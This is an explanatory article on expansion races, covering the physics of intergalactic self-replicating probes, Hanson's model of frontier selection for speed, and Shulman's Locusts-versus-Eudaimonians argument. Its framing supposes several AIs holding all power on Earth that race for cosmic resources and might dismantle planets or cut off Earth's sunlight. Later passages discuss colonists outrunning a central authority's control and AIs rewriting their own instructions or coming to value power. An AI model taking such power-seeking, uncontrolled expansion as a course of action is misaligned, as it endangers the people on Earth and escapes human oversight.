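# Expansion races between AIs and the burning of the cosmic commons

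## The reachable universe and how machines could settle it

An expansion race is a contest to settle space before a rival does. Writers on the far future first discussed such races between human colonists or alien civilizations. Some people who study AI worry about a version in which the contestants are machines that all start from our solar system.

Suppose several AIs together hold all the effective power on Earth. Each needs matter and energy for its aims, and nearly all it could ever get is around other stars, where nobody owns it yet. These unowned resources are the cosmic commons. The fastest way to reach them is to build launch equipment from the nearest planets and power it with the sun's light. Earth is one of those planets and depends on that light. An AI that left Earth habitable and sunlit would give up some material and perhaps some time. Without rivals, an AI might accept that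 loss even if it cared only slightly about the people living there. Could it do the same while competing with other AIs?

Sparing Earth in this sense requires more than keeping some humans alive in shelters or as uploads (minds running on computers). Another worry is that contestants will use up matter and energy to get ahead of one another, leaving less for any other purpose. This is what "burning the commons" means. Both worries depend on how much of the universe contestants can claim and what it takes to claim it.

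### How far a craft can get

The expansion of space carries distant galaxies apart. Cosmologists track it with the scale factor, a(t), which is the size of space at time t relative to its size today. In the standard model of cosmology, the growth of a(t) is speeding up, and distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Dividing the ordinary distance to a distant galaxy by the scale factor gives its comoving distance, which stays roughly constant as space expands.

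Every traveller slows down on that grid, because each square takes longer to cross than the one before. The astronomer David Kipping gives the formula in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), a model of self-replicating probes spreading between galaxies. A front moving at speed u through its surroundings covers comoving distance at the rate u/a(t), so its total progress is the integral of u/a(t) over the time it travels. If a(t) grows exponentially, that integral has an upper limit, so even light travelling for ever only approaches a fixed comoving distance.

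Light leaving Earth now can reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light-years away, a limit called the event horizon, according to the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Ord puts about 20 billion galaxies inside it, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. We can see much further, out to 46.4 billion light-years, because the light now arriving from the most distant regions set out when they were far closer. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe are still close enough for anything from Earth to affect. The reachable region shrinks slightly every year, and in about 150 billion years it will contain only the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours.

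Galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light-years away recede faster than light, but some of them are still within reach because the expansion of the space behind a light beam also helps carry the beam away from us. Drawing the boundary of the reachable universe at that distance is therefore a common mistake.

A craft with mass can't travel at the speed of light, so it can reach less of the universe than light can. If it keeps up a fraction f of light speed, it gets f times as far as light would, and the volume within its reach is f³ times as large. At half the speed of light, it can reach an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. At a tenth of light speed, it can reach a thousandth of the volume.

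The expansion of the universe drains momentum from a coasting craft, so it has to burn fuel on the way, or stop and relaunch now and then, to hold its speed. According to Anders Sandberg's *Space races* (2018), a probe launched at half light speed gets about 4 billion light-years from home if it coasts the whole way and about 7.7 billion if it re-accelerates continuously, which lets it reach seven times the volume. Stopping every billion years gives nearly all of that gain. The stops matter much less for craft very close to light speed.

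All of this assumes that dark energy, the unexplained cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant, which recent evidence has put in doubt. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, put the current evidence for a changing dark energy at 3.2 to 3.4 standard deviations, short of the five that physicists want before claiming a discovery. In the rival model they plot, matter dominates the universe again in about 6 billion years and the expansion slows. The event horizon would then disappear, and a traveller with enough time could reach any galaxy. Specialists disagree sharply about the result. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes one leading cosmologist who is "very convinced" by it and another who is even more certain that its interpretation is wrong.

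### A settlement design

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the most detailed account of how machines could cover such distances. To study the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, Armstrong and Sandberg examined how hard it would be for one civilization to spread to every galaxy it could reach. They made two large assumptions: that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, and that machines can take over any task. The colonists in their scenario are human, but machines do all the work, so the design would serve an AI equally well.

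In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, settlement begins with collecting energy. Machines lay out one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to dig up the planet and throw the material into orbit. Factories there turn it into lightweight mirrors and heat engines, which beam power back to the surface to speed up the digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each load takes five years to become working collectors, that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, and that only half of the planet is usable. Growth is still exponential, so Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

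The design is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors circling the sun at about Mercury's present distance. Half of Mercury's material would make a reflecting layer about half a millimetre thick all the way around the sun. Building the swarm would not require dismantling Earth, but Earth orbits outside it, so a swarm with no gaps would block Earth's sunlight.

A self-replicating probe, or seed, founds each new colony. Armstrong and Sandberg put the mass of its replicating part at 30 grams. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Data storage as dense as DNA would fit the blueprints and the controlling AI into a few grams. Their upper limit is 500 tons, taken from a cautious 1980 design.

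Fixed launchers at home, such as magnetic coilguns, supply the speed, so the probe need carry only what it takes to stop. That is still the hard part. To bring a final mass m₁ to rest from speed v, a rocket must start braking with a mass of

m₀ = m₁ × exp[artanh(v/c) / s],

where c is the speed of light and s measures the quality of the engine: about 0.57 for antimatter, 0.084 for nuclear fusion and 0.040 for fission. Because s sits inside an exponential, a weak engine gets into trouble quickly. A fusion rocket needs about 14 tonnes to stop 30 grams from 80% of light speed, and more than a billion tonnes to stop the same 30 grams from 99%. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore give each engine a speed it can cope with.

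Dust is the other hazard. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The design compensates by sending 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed and two at the lower speeds. The last two columns of the table show how long the launch would take up the swarm's whole output, first for the 30-gram replicator and then for the 500-ton one.

| Braking engine | Launch speed | Probe mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes sent | Energy (joules) | Time, 30 g | Time, 500 t |
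|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of c | 35 t | 116 million | 231 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% of c | 15 t | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% of c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None (expansion slows the probe) | 99% of c | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes | 754 years |

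The galaxy counts run well below Ord's mainly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and let their probes coast.

On arrival, a probe brakes, lands on an asteroid or planet and copies itself. Its descendants take a planet apart, build a second swarm and launch it at every star in the new galaxy at roughly the same time. Two or three generations of probes are enough to get to every reachable star. In the economist Robin Hanson's model, by contrast, colonists hop from star to star over many generations.

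Armstrong and Sandberg offer the design as a feasibility study. They say they do not expect events to follow it, or a whole star's output to go into one project, but they argue that a civilization with a few stars could power the launch with its spare energy. They are least confident about the braking rockets and the dust. If large grains were ten times as common as they assume, probes would struggle to get beyond the Local Group. Even on their own figures, the first launches might have to start from staging posts outside the Milky Way, where dust is thinner. The 30-gram figure is also a guess, and with the heavy replicator the hours in the last column become centuries or millennia. That delay is small compared with a journey of billions of years, but it matters a great deal if a rival is ready to launch this week.

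### One AI or several

Competitors in a race would aim for the highest possible speed, which the 2013 design did not. The energy needed to approach the speed of light depends on the Lorentz factor, γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the craft's speed and c is the speed of light. The craft's kinetic energy is (γ − 1) times its rest energy, which is the energy equivalent of its mass. At half the speed of light, γ is 1.15, so the launch takes energy equivalent to 15% of the craft's mass. γ rises to 1.67 at 80% of light speed, 7.1 at 99%, and 22.4 at 99.9%.

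Accelerating a craft to 99.9% of the speed of light takes three and a half times as much energy as accelerating it to 99%, and makes it less than 1% faster. Ignoring the expansion of space, the faster craft would arrive about nine million years earlier on a journey of a billion light-years.

Those nine million years would matter little to a single AI in control of the solar system. With no competitor on the way, it would lose only the galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of reach and the fuel that stars burn in the meantime. It could choose a speed that suits its available resources, or wait for a better engine. Civilizations elsewhere might contest the more distant galaxies, but they would not be starting from the same place. Several AIs under an agreement that none of them could break would be in much the same position as a single AI.

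Several AIs without such an agreement face a different problem if whoever reaches a star first keeps it. Sandberg assumes this first-comer rule because an owner able to turn matter into energy can threaten to destroy its holdings rather than surrender them. An invader would then use up resources on the attack and gain none, so invasion is not worthwhile unless the invader wants something other than resources. Under this rule, the size of a lead hardly matters. An AI gains as much from reaching a given star a day before its rivals as from reaching it nine million years before them, and it gains nothing if it arrives a day late.

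Slack is the amount of resources an AI can spend on aims other than competing without losing its place. An AI with no rivals has a great deal of slack. A competing AI's slack depends on the size of its lead and on what its rivals are spending, and any material, sunlight or time it gives up for Earth's sake has to come out of that amount.

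## Why the frontier would belong to the fastest colonizers

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) argued that colonists at the frontier of a long race would end up with no resources to spare. Hanson was thinking of alien civilizations and our own distant descendants, but the argument applies whatever the colonists are made of, and even if none of them wants a race. It relies on a selection effect, in which the lineages that travel fastest come to occupy the frontier. A lineage here means a colony and all the colonies descended from it.

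### The premises

The argument needs five premises:

1. Nothing travels faster than light, so colonists who have fallen far behind a fast frontier have little power over what happens there.
2. Colonists differ in their aims from the start, or their aims change as they multiply.
3. Each colony acts on its own. It decides when to launch new seeds, how many to launch and how fast they go, and its descendants tend to keep its habits.
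4. Nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so the first-comer rule holds.
5. The process runs long enough, without meeting another civilization's colonies, for differences in speed to sort the colonists.

Suppose a thousand lineages leave the same star. All but one hold back some resources at each stop, perhaps to make art or protect the local planets. The remaining lineage puts everything into its next launch. It pulls slightly further ahead at every stop, and the others can't have the systems it reaches first. Far enough out, every colony at the frontier descends from that lineage or from an even faster offshoot. The other 999 may be flourishing and content nearer home, but they have no say in how the frontier colonies treat the next star.

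Hanson defends the fourth premise by asking how anyone could enforce a claim to an unreached system against seeds arriving at a large fraction of light speed. The second premise is easier to doubt for AIs than for living things, because software can copy itself exactly. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), an experimental study of models that reproduce and mutate, points out that a language model can set its mutation rate to zero, after which its lineage stops evolving. But the premise would also hold if the colonizers differed from the start, as several AIs with different aims would.

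There is little evidence that selection would operate in space. Hanson cites only one simulation of it, Bainbridge's *Computer simulation of cultural drift* (1984), in which each colony's culture changes at random in ways that matter little in practice. Bainbridge's main findings suggest a messier process than a race. The simulated civilizations grew into irregular shapes, left habitable worlds near home unsettled and expanded more slowly than earlier models had predicted. The case for a fast frontier therefore rests on reasoning from the premises.

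### The slow, peaceful expanders

Hanson was answering astronomers who expected civilizations to spread slowly, if at all. In *Galactic Civilizations*, Newman and Sagan (1978) treated colonization as diffusion, the process by which ink spreads through still water. They started from the fact that a population growing by a steady percentage eventually outgrows any possible expansion. At 2% a year, it would fill every habitable planet within reach in about 500 years, even if its ships flew at the speed of light. They argued that every lasting civilization must therefore hold its growth close to zero, and that a civilization with little growth has little reason to send people away.

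Newman and Sagan imagined a civilization launching one space city of 10,000 people per century. Its frontier advances about a millionth of a parsec a year, or three millionths of the speed of light, which is slower than the Voyager probes. Colonists from the nearest civilization would need more than 30 million years to reach Earth. With no population growth, they would need 13 billion years, roughly the age of the universe. Faster ships would hardly help, because most of the time passes between launches.

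These results depend heavily on the colonists being people in large, expensive ships. A colony could launch millions of seeds as light as Armstrong and Sandberg's without straining its resources. Hanson made a more basic objection, that population models of this kind fix the colonists' behaviour in advance, usually by analogy with animals or human history. He wanted to let colonists choose from a wide range of strategies and then work out which ones would still be present at the frontier.

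In a 1983 paper that Hanson quotes, Sagan and Newman also argued that violent civilizations destroy themselves soon after they invent sufficiently terrible weapons. The civilizations that live long enough to settle much of the galaxy would therefore be the ones least inclined to conquer it. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis thought the limits to growth would have a similar effect and fill the galaxy with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

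Sagan and Newman's argument also relies on selection, but theirs happens before anyone leaves home and favours restraint, while Hanson's happens later, at the frontier, and favours speed. Both can occur, so the question is how thoroughly the first removes fast colonizers. Sagan and Newman accepted that restraint would have to extend to every state and every individual "with very high precision". If one fast lineage survives, Hanson's argument can start from there.

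*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) makes the same reply to a later theory, in which fast expanders exhaust their resources and collapse, leaving only the slow ones. The collapse would have to come before they settled other stars, and it would have to happen on almost every home world. The paper adds that rapidly expanding societies on Earth displaced slower ones. I'd be wary of that analogy

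, because homelands on Earth traded with their frontiers and often stayed richer than them, which Hanson's model rules out.

Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, doubts that advanced civilizations would want to spread. The urge to fill every niche and leave many descendants is a product of biological evolution, and minds that no longer reproduce biologically would have little use for it. Ćirković expects them to resemble city-states, devoted to efficient computation and compact because long distances would slow it down. This claim about typical motives doesn't defeat Hanson's argument, which needs only a single exception. But Ćirković also doubts that natural selection would still govern how such minds change. If they deliberately chose what their successors would want, and kept to that choice, the second premise would fail.

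### The model

In Hanson's model, a seed lands at a star and grows a colony for s years. The colony then spends everything it has gathered on new seeds, which fly x light-years at speed v. The time from one landing to the next is T = s + x/v, plus any delay in stopping. The model assumes that technology has stopped improving, that all stars are alike, and that a seed can't try a second target once it has picked one.

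The number of seeds that each colony delivers to the next region is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is the resources the colony has gathered, C is the cost of one more seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. R rises with the length of the wait, and A rises with the length of the hop. At the leading edge almost every star is still empty, so each seed that survives the flight gains a system. The frontier's speed is x/T, the distance covered per generation divided by the time a generation takes. The strategy that wins the frontier is the one that makes x/T as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or more. If G were lower, the lineage would die out.

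At a stable frontier G is exactly 1, meaning that on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony, whether it launches ten or ten trillion. Suppose instead that every frontier colony produced four surviving daughters. A colony could then launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, or aim at stars a little further away and lose more seeds on the way. It would still replace itself, and its descendants would pull ahead of everyone else's and become the new frontier. They could then do the same, and the process would continue until no surplus remained to trade for speed.

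A frontier spreading as a sphere needs slightly more than one survivor per colony, because each generation has a larger surface to cover. The excess over one shrinks with distance from the origin. At 10,000 light-years, colonies making hops of 140 light-years would need about 1.03 survivors each.

### A worked example

Hanson leaves R and A as general functions. The example below is this reference's own, with round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Let

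R = (s/s₀)^k, C = 1 and A = e^(μx).

Since a seed costs one unit of resources, s₀ is the time a colony needs to afford its first seed. The exponent k sets how steeply resources grow, and μ is the death rate of seeds per light-year of flight. Setting G = 1 gives the longest hop a colony can afford after waiting s years:

x = (k/μ) × ln(s/s₀).

If w is the frontier's speed, then 1/w = T/x = 1/v + s/x. With the flight speed v fixed, the frontier moves fastest when s/x, the waiting time per light-year gained, is smallest. That means minimizing s/ln(s/s₀), which happens when ln(s/s₀) = 1. The best wait is therefore e × s₀, or about 2.718 s₀, and the best hop is k/μ.

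Now take s₀ = 10 years, k = 14, μ = 0.1 per light-year and a flight speed of 0.9c. Half of the seeds die every seven light-years. Colonies wait 27 years, launch e¹⁴ or about 1.2 million seeds, and expect one of them to survive a hop of 140 light-years. The flight takes 156 years, so the frontier advances at 140/183, or 0.766c. Shorter and longer waits both give a slower frontier:

| Wait at each star | Longest hop with one survivor | Seeds launched | Frontier speed |
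|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 57 light-years | 292 | 0.727c |
| 20 years | 97 light-years | 16,384 | 0.759c |
| 27.2 years | 140 light-years | 1.2 million | 0.766c |
| 40 years | 194 light-years | 268 million | 0.759c |
| 60 years | 251 light-years | 78 billion | 0.741c |

Hanson's general equation for the wave's speed, w, gives the same result. It sets 1/w equal to 1/v plus the ratio of the death rate per light-year to the colony's growth rate per year at launch. After 27.2 years the growth rate is 14/27.2, or 0.515 a year, so 1/w = 1/0.9 + 0.1/0.515 = 1.305, and w is 0.766c.

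Suppose another lineage keeps half of its resources at every stop for other aims. It needs 28.6 years to produce the same 1.2 million seeds, so it loses 1.4 years per hop and advances at 0.760c, which is less than 1% slower. But over a billion light-years it makes about seven million hops and arrives roughly 10 million years late, long after the faster lineage has taken every system it wanted.

Holding back half of its resources delays a colony so little per hop because growth in the example is steep enough that waiting 5% longer makes up the loss. With k = 2, the colony would have to wait 41% longer. A lineage that held back only a millionth of its resources would lose about a minute per hop, or 14 years over a billion light-years. Without random delays, even that lineage would eventually lose the race, but the timing of real launches and landings would vary by far more than a minute.

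The number of stops matters just as much. With a death rate a hundred times lower, the best hop grows to 14,000 light-years, and the lineage that keeps half its resources falls behind by only about 100,000 years per billion light-years. It falls behind at the stops, so selection has fewer chances to act when seeds can fly very far without stopping.

### Tough seeds and patient launches

Frontier colonists would spend far more resources per seed to make their seeds tougher. If seeds die at a constant rate per light-year, halving that rate reduces the number needed for one survivor to its square root. A million seeds with half the death rate would then do as well as a trillion plain ones, and so would a thousand with a quarter of the death rate. In the example, a colony could replace its 1.2 million seeds with about 1,100 that die at half the rate, so it could spend up to 1,100 times as many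 resources on each. If it could also adjust how long it waits and how far its seeds travel, it would break even at about 16,000 times the resources per seed.

The model also implies that colonists in a hurry shouldn't launch as soon as they can. In the example, each extra year a colony waits increases the longest hop its resources allow. Early in the wait, an extra year adds more distance than the average year so far, so the colony gains by staying. At the best moment to launch, another year would add 5.15 light-years, the same as the average. If a colony's percentage growth rate never fell, it would never lose by waiting another year. So if the death rate in flight is constant, frontier colonists launch only after their local growth has started to slow.

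Hanson applies this to the first departure as well. Colonists who wanted their descendants to hold the frontier would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here, which has long been accelerating, had begun to slow. An AI in a race could therefore benefit from building at home first. This inference is weaker than the result it rests on, because Hanson derived that result for a frontier with unchanging technology and colonists who don't mind risk. He admitted that the start of colonization needs a model with technological change and caution about risk.

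### Falling behind

Random delays push some colonies off the leading edge. Other colonists already hold some of the stars behind that edge, so a surviving seed may find its target taken. If half the targets are taken, a colony must deliver two seeds, on average, to gain one system. In the example, this has the same effect as giving up half its resources, so the colony can advance at no more than 0.760c. Its descendants fall further back, where even fewer systems are empty.

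These stragglers nevertheless grow in number each generation. Hanson assumes that they keep their ancestors' preferences, so they value a landing more the closer it is to the frontier. A daughter colony that lands further back is worth less to its parent than the parent's own position, so the parent does best by making up for this with more daughters. In Hanson's notation, the value of a colony equals G × Q times the value of a daughter colony, where Q is the chance that a seed finds an empty system. Because each daughter is worth less, G × Q must exceed 1.

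The interior can stay uncrowded even when each generation founds more colonies, because stragglers also leave to chase the frontier. They just stay longer at each star and settle for a wider range of stars. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The race uses up the resources that support rapid growth, but may leave starlight or the mass of stars, which take too long to harvest. Hanson doesn't estimate the total burned, which requires an energy budget such as Sandberg's.

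Hanson used this picture to ask whether aliens could have passed through our region long ago and left it looking empty. He acknowledged a gap in the picture, which is that a second, slower wave could follow the first and live on what it left. If the second wave moved at 79% of the first one's speed, it would cover about half as much volume, so a large part of the settled universe might belong to colonists with quite different preferences.

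### What Hanson changed in 2008

Hanson returned to the argument in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), an essay about life a million years from now. "Hardscrapple" refers to the hard life, without luxuries, that he expects frontier colonists to lead. Hanson gives his assumptions at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants. One assumption is that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in a single voyage, which Armstrong and Sandberg's intergalactic probes would violate.

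The largest addition is coordination before departure. Hanson imagines a strong central government that lasts a million years and ensures that all colonists have nearly the same personality. Each colonist would also work to prevent deviation in its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self. If that personality preferred slow colonization, the third premise would fail, and the frontier would not belong to the fastest.

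A central authority has limited time to establish control over colonists, starting when competitive colonization becomes possible. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer, more advanced expeditions later to overrun anyone who left without permission. That threat weakens as growth at home slows. Colonists with equal technology and a head start are hard to catch if they travel near the speed of light, and they can dodge weapons fired from far away. Once colonists are numerous, varied and fast enough, the central authority can no longer restrain them with threats or rewards.

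Combined with the 1998 result on launch timing, this makes it hard for a central authority to control colonists. Those trying to win the frontier leave after growth at home has slowed, when the centre is also losing its ability to overtake them. Any limits on their behaviour would have to be in place by then and travel with the seeds.

We also can't infer from selection at the frontier how likely a civilization is to reach this stage. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, treat the chance that a quiet civilization becomes an expanding one as a separate unknown, and allow that it could be very small. They also infer that expanding civilizations, if any exist, move very fast, since we would probably see slower ones as large altered regions in our sky. That fits a frontier of fast colonizers, but it isn't evidence about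 why they would be fast.

Colonists would still cooperate while competing. In the 2008 essay, an intense race can favour what Hanson calls threads, lines of related colonies that exclude outsiders and avoid sending two seeds to the same star. Threads that waste fewer seeds gain a larger share of the frontier. Members of a thread cooperate closely, but only in ways that help them keep up in the race.

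Hanson also revised his 1998 account of the burnt-out interior, in which nearly everyone left to chase the frontier. In 2008 he pointed out that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few colonists behind for good. Selection against leaving them is weak, because diverting a tiny fraction of resources at stars far behind the frontier slows the lineage very little. The colonists who stay can develop their own star and then resettle the deserted ones around it, filling the region again within a fairly short time.

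Those who settle first can hold on indefinitely, since defending a developed system takes far fewer resources than conquering it from another star. Most of the settled universe would eventually lie behind the frontier, and its character would depend on what the colonists chose to leave there as they passed through. Hanson calls those choices somewhat arbitrary, because selection for speed does little to determine them.

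This considerably weakens the bleakest reading of the 1998 paper. A lineage must be fast to have any influence over a distant region, but its speed doesn't determine what it does there afterwards. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, has made the related objection that colonists with very different ultimate goals could all expand at full speed first and pursue those goals later. The concession is less reassuring about anything in the way during the expansion, because frontier colonists still try to grow as fast as possible at each star and neglect the long-term consequences for the place they are about to leave.

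For the evolutionary analysis to apply, Hanson says, personalities must be stable enough from one generation to the next, colonization must continue for enough generations, and the colonists must vary enough. A little variation could be enough. If just one or two of the original colonists were determined to win the frontier whatever it took, and the race lasted for enough generations, Hanson expects their descendants would hold it.

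## Whether selection has enough time and variation to work

Hanson never says how many generations or how much variation selection would need. In 2012, Carl Shulman put rough numbers on the problem with a thought experiment about two civilizations that start near each other at about the same time, in an otherwise unsettled universe.

### Locusts and Eudaimonians

Shulman's "Locusts" want only to expand as quickly as possible, and the lives they produce along the way are worth little or are miserable. His "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly top speed if they wait to create these lives until they reach the most distant galaxies available. Shulman therefore expected them to be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, who have no use for resources except expansion, so a roughly even start would lead to a roughly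 even split.

Unlike a Locust probe, a Eudaimonian probe has to carry instructions to stop racing one day. Both need maps of the sky, a library of engineering and an AI capable of running the whole enterprise, perhaps many exabytes in all (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add a billionth to this. The data would be a small part of a probe that also carries engines, shielding and factory equipment, so the instructions might slow travel by only a trillionth. The instructions could simply be to obey later orders, which would travel behind the frontier.

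Over ten billion light-years, a trillionth is a hundredth of a light-year, or between three and four days of travel. Collisions, nearby supernovae and the spacing of stars would shift arrival times by far more. If these factors scattered each side's arrival times with a standard deviation of one year, the Eudaimonians would still win 49.7% of the systems both sides wanted.

Shulman's figure of a trillionth may be too low for very small seeds. In Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator, the data and the AI account for a few grams, so a billionth more data would add about a ten-billionth to its mass. But extra mass slows a craft very little near the speed of light. At 99% of light speed, with the launch energy fixed, adding a given fraction to a craft's mass lowers its speed by less than a fiftieth of that fraction. Over ten billion light-years, the replicator with more data would arrive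 about a week later.

A head start can outweigh a small speed penalty only because room is limited. If the Eudaimonians began with a lead of ten light-years, Locusts travelling a trillionth faster would need ten trillion light-years to catch up. That is about 600 times the distance that light leaving Earth today can ever cover, assuming dark energy stays constant. In a universe with unlimited room, even the smallest speed penalty would eventually let the Locusts overtake. After a trillion trillion light-years, they would be a trillion light-years ahead, and would have surrounded the Eudaimonians and taken nearly everything, except perhaps a region some billions of light-years across.

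Shulman accepted that both sides would burn resources during the race. Locust machines behind the frontier would try almost anything to help. They might take apart whole solar systems to build many-stage rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up, or turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes whose data could help the leaders go a trillionth faster. The Eudaimonians would do the same wherever the gain was noticeable, because reaching more systems means more good lives in the end. But extra speed is worth only as much as the unclaimed systems it could help them reach. Once they reached the last systems, there would be nothing left to win and so no reason to burn them, and Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to cut back well before then.

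The supply of unclaimed galaxies shrinks slowly, though. Ord's count of 20 billion reachable galaxies implies an average spacing of about ten million light-years. A frontier four-fifths of the way out would still have some 400 unclaimed galaxies ahead of it for each one it was passing through. Burning a galaxy there could be worthwhile if it decided who got the rest. If seeds instead fly straight from home to their final targets, nearly every galaxy is a final destination from the start, and there is much less reason to burn it.

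Locusts could gain an advantage by continuing to burn resources after Eudaimonians had stopped. Shulman's argument is a case of what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do and so have no built-in disadvantage. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, uses locusts to show how the assumption could fail. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wanted to use the galaxy for anything, even making paperclips, would be reluctant to do that. How much locusts could gain this way depends on the physics of space travel, on which Carlsmith claims no expertise.

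### Copying errors and changing minds

The Eudaimonians' plan has to survive billions of years of copying. Living things mutate in every generation, but Shulman pointed out that digital probes could make meaningful mutations many orders of magnitude rarer by comparing redundant copies and using error-correcting codes.

Suppose a probe's instructions fill one gigabyte, and each flight corrupts one bit in a million in every stored copy. A probe with seven copies can settle each bit by majority vote, which fails only where at least four copies are wrong at the same place. The chance of any wrong bit in the instructions is then about three in ten trillion per colony.

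That is negligible for a single line of descent. But selection needs only one faster mutant somewhere, and 10²² colonies would produce about three billion errors. Most would be harmless or fatal, but some might be neither. With eleven copies of the instructions in each probe, the expected number of errors in the entire reachable universe falls to 0.04. The copies would fill only eleven gigabytes per probe, so this protection would take almost no extra resources.

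Voting of this kind corrects random, independent errors, but it doesn't help if the checking machinery is flawed or a colony's AI decides to rewrite its instructions. Colonists that learn may also come to value power for its own sake after long pursuing it as a means to other ends. Carlsmith sees a selection pressure in that direction, and adds that agents that don't care whether their values change don't have to use resources to prevent it. In 1998, Hanson left the question of how colonists' preferences drift under selection to future work.

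*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies to the philosopher Émile Torres, who predicted that space settlers would split into many species and fight endlessly. It relies on Ćirković's argument that natural selection would stop applying to minds once they were no longer biological. Yet it also predicts that an AI that maximizes spaceships would quickly defeat one that maximizes paperclips, if they started with equal resources, and would spread its own values instead. This would also be selection, acting on differences present from the start. Shulman's reasoning applies here too, since the paperclip maximizer could build spaceships first and paperclips later.

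Error correction also protects the Locusts' aims. If one of several AIs leaves the solar system wanting only to expand, its backup copies will preserve that aim as faithfully as the Eudaimonians' copies preserve theirs.

### Patience, mutants and defence

Hanson largely agreed with Shulman in the comments. He said a group that controls a large share of the initial frontier can control a large share of the resources that survive the race, but it must first compete as aggressively as everyone else. It can use a star system for its own ends only once that system is too far behind the frontier to affect it. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

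Another commenter accepted that noise or an early launch might cancel out a small handicap, but thought the plan needed several more assumptions. It would require that no mutant inside the Eudaimonian wave had a large enough advantage to displace the rest. The settlers would also have to be able to defend their systems with few resources, because otherwise they would spend everything on attack and defence. And somebody would have to build the probes, even though the builders would gain nothing personally from happy lives in distant galaxies and plain replicators would be easier to make.

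Shulman doubted that plain replicators would have much support, because sending out the first seeds takes a huge mobilization and Locusts aren't an exciting cause. Probes with a purpose beyond replication could send back scientific information and help defend home against aliens. Within our galaxy, they could even return materials on slow orbits that take many millions of years.

Shulman's argument about defence relied on the great distances between stars. Having to guard a system might spoil very patient plans, such as drawing out its energy over trillions of years so that computers could run colder and do more with it. But the owners could still use up the resources on computation before an attacker arrived. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people say that defence wins in space. If it doesn't, peaceful settlers would have to keep up in an arms race with locusts, which have no other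 use for the resources that they would prefer.

Another comment suggested that colonists behind the frontier might do research and gather energy, then send the results and the energy forward by laser. That would weaken Hanson's picture of a frontier acting on its own. It would also give large, cooperative groups an advantage over lone racers, whatever their goals.

### How many stops

A lineage with other aims falls behind at its stops, so the number of stops largely determines how much selection can do. A frontier advancing at 0.766c, as in the earlier worked example, can cover at most 12.6 billion light-years of comoving distance. At 140 light-years per hop, that allows about 90 million stops, or generations.

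This count assumes a suitable star every 140 light-years, but most of the route lies between galaxies. A straight line of 12.6 billion light-years would pass about 1,300 galaxies at Ord's average spacing. If they were all as wide as the Milky Way, crossing each one in short hops would take at most about 700 generations. But seeds that can survive ten million light-years between galaxies may not need short hops inside them, and could stop just once in each galaxy. The exception is if dust is what kills them, because dust is much thinner outside galaxies. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, every galaxy gets its own probes directly from home, and local spread takes only two or three more generations.

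The last column below is for a lineage that loses 1.4 years at every stop, like the lineage in the earlier example that held back half of its resources.

| Route to the edge of the reachable universe | Generations | Total time lost |
|---|---|---|
| A star every 140 light-years all the way | 90 million | 126 million years |
| Short hops inside galaxies, single jumps between them | About 900,000 | 1.3 million years |
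| One stop per galaxy | About 1,300 | 1,800 years |
| Direct launch to each galaxy, then local spread | 3 or 4 | About 5 years |

On a journey of ten billion years, an error of one part in two billion in the launch speed would affect the arrival time as much as a five-year delay. Selection could hardly favor the less wasteful lineage on the basis of differences that small.

Hanson's 2008 limit of a million light-years per voyage rules out the last two rows for most galaxies. It also makes leaving the Milky Way hard, since the next large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light-years away. Hanson expected the frontier to slow outside the galaxy, with colonists saving resources before they left and valuing dwarf galaxies as places to restock. If they couldn't leave the Milky Way, the race would last about 700 generations.

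Probes that gathered matter and copied themselves in flight could restore many of the missing generations. They would also have time to improve their engines on the way. But they would first have to accelerate everything they collected to their own speed, and the energy this takes rises steeply near the speed of light.

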